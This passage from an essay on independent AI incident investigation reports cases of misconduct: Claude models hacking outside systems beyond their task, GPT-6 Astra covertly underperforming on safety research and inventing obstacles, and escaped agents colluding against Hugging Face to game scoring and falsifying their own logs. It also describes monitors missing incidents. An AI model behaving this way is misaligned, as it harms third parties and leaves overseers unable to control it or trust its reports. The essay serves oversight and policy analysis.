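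NHTSA is running a separate inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) traces it to October 2025, when a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished correcting the software on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction.

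This does not prove that the correction failed. If it had halved the rate of incidents and the cars had then driven four times as far as before, two-thirds of the incidents would still have come afterwards. NHTSA has not made the total count public, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is mildly encouraging, although police do not see every passing car.

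NHTSA can force a recall. The NTSB can only recommend one, but it has no earlier decision about the correction to defend.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had given each model a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

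Anthropic had far more evidence than the NTSB had in Tempe. It had the transcripts (complete activity logs, including the models' written reasoning), the weights and the training records, and it could rerun the models. Its first explanation was still wrong. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took those statements at face value.

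In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly. The usual worry about such inquiries is that they will accept an alarming explanation when an innocent one is correct. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate models, points out that researchers who look closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations.

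The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified systems as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to bias, but part of the gap may have been reasonable, because the original model had been told it had no internet access and the fresh copies saw the evidence without that context.

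A second experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added stronger signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. So a mistaken belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

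Reminders about the limits of the task had a similar effect. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Crash investigators cannot rerun a pilot's decisions in this way.

Tools for reading the model's activations contributed less, giving only weak evidence that its written statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is odd, since the inquiry's first conclusion failed because it relied on written reasoning. The experiments that changed the input deserve more weight, although Anthropic warns that its simulated responses may have made the model behave unusually.

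Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. Biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly.

Preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. In August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, its staff noticed transcripts that their July search had not found. These included the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

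METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. By late November, METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its publications. It could usefully check how Anthropic chose its experiments and rerun the comparison of evidence with the original instructions included. Anthropic's assessment deals mainly with what the models did, so METR could also ask why nobody noticed during the individual runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The NTSB asked a similar kind of question about Uber's operators.

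### A drop in performance that OpenAI could not explain

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes an investigation prompted by employees' observations rather than by a crash or intrusion. Employees had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse.

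The comparison is good evidence that the stated purpose mattered, because the tasks were otherwise matched. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Many of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing these would arguably have been right. It did not find the exact cause of the gap.

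The association between the model's ethical doubts and its poor work has at least two possible explanations. The doubts may have reduced the model's effort, or training may have produced both the doubts and the poor work. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by retraining the model from an earlier stage with some of the training tasks removed. Only OpenAI has the model and training data needed to do this, and each attempt would be expensive.

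Outside investigators might therefore have done no better at finding the cause. But with access to several companies' models, they could have given each model the same matched tasks and learned whether the problem was specific to OpenAI's training. They could also have checked whether the tasks were equally difficult. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so other companies may have the same problem without knowing it.

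### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI involved outsiders when it investigated another failure. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the OpenAI *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

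Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Early news reports had described the attack as an attempt to do well on the test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

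The outside researchers' questions also improved the evidence. Their first visit was meant to last two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had put the data together and again to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

The agents had tampered with some of that evidence. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. Unlike an aircraft's autopilot, which cannot edit the flight data recorder, a capable agent may be able to access its own log. METR argued in October that companies should protect logging and monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

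OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not examine the company's decisions as the NTSB had examined Uber's. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, apart from the removals they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

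Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests they hid a finding. But an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider whether the company would invite them back.

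### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the aviation model. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to identify and reduce risks. Like investigators under Annex 13, they do not establish blame or liability. They can enter premises and demand evidence, and obstructing them is an offence. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they require, the kind of conduct at issue in the Cruise case.

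The transport secretary both authorises the vehicles and appoints the inspectors, so the inspectors' independence will depend on how the department treats them. Britain's air accident investigators belong to the same department and have a good reputation, which suggests the arrangement can work. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no record to judge yet. Their powers are also limited to road vehicles.

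The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of system but leaves most of the investigation to the company. Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report a serious incident to a national authority, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for learned systems because the provider could otherwise retrain a network and lose the version that failed.

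Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply. A separate duty, in force since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It is less clear what happens when the model is not on the market. OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face as an internal prototype it never intended to release.

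Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office (*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*), a U.S. federal bill introduced in June would require dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to be reported to the Secretary of Commerce.

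Reporting laws help authorities learn about an incident only if the company knows about it. Anthropic could not have reported its January incident before August, whatever the deadline.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

After the Hugging Face attack, several people asked for an inquiry that OpenAI did not control. A coalition of AI policy and research leaders wrote to the Trump administration, as MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a letter asking the company whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, with a deadline of 24 September.

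Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a permanent federal body modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the attack and OpenAI's conduct.

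METR wants companies to track incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues did not have this much access, and anyone pursuing the questions that Anthropic and OpenAI left open would need it.

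DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents in November 2026. The United States had a similar board for computer security from 2022, staffed by officials and industry experts. It had no power to compel evidence, yet in 2024 it published a severe report on Microsoft's security failures. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An act of Congress would make a new board harder to abolish, but the board would still need the power to compel evidence from uncooperative companies.

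Companies can object that an investigator would learn their most valuable secrets and might leak them. For commercial reasons, OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 verbatim extracts of its agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for confidential information, and the NTSB has long worked with manufacturers' private designs. Stolen weights would do more damage than a stolen drawing of a valve, because a thief could run the model immediately. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An investigator could reduce the danger by working on the company's premises and leaving the weights there.

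Experts are also scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Borrowing the company's own engineers, as the NTSB does under its party system, would partly help, but investigators would still need enough specialists of their own to notice a missing experiment. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so money to hire them exists outside both government and the AI companies.

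The number of incidents is less of an obstacle than it seems, because investigators don't need to examine every one. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and there are certainly many more. The NTSB investigates only a tiny fraction of road crashes. Arnold and Llerena propose opening an investigation only when a clear trigger is met. If one trigger were unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, the publicly known cases of 2026 would have led to a manageable number of inquiries.

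The amount of data in each case is harder to manage. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for misconduct by Claude. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors, one kind missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. An independent body could at least use several companies' models and check a random sample of transcripts by hand.

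It would probably also be slower. The NTSB took 20 months to complete its report on Tempe, while Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts within about two months of disclosing their incidents. But Anthropic blames its haste for the mistake in its July account. In these cases, publishing the facts early and the explanation later would be better than giving a quick verdict on what a model believed.

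Jurisdiction is the most difficult problem. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, and several state attorneys general took an interest, so prosecutors may want the same transcripts and witnesses as a safety investigator. Arnold and Llerena propose giving one agency priority, which Congress could do for federal agencies. Setting priorities would be harder when the developer, the computers running the model and the victim are in different countries. Annex 13 assigns the investigation of an airliner crash based on where it happened, but no treaty settles which country's investigator may take an AI agent's logs.
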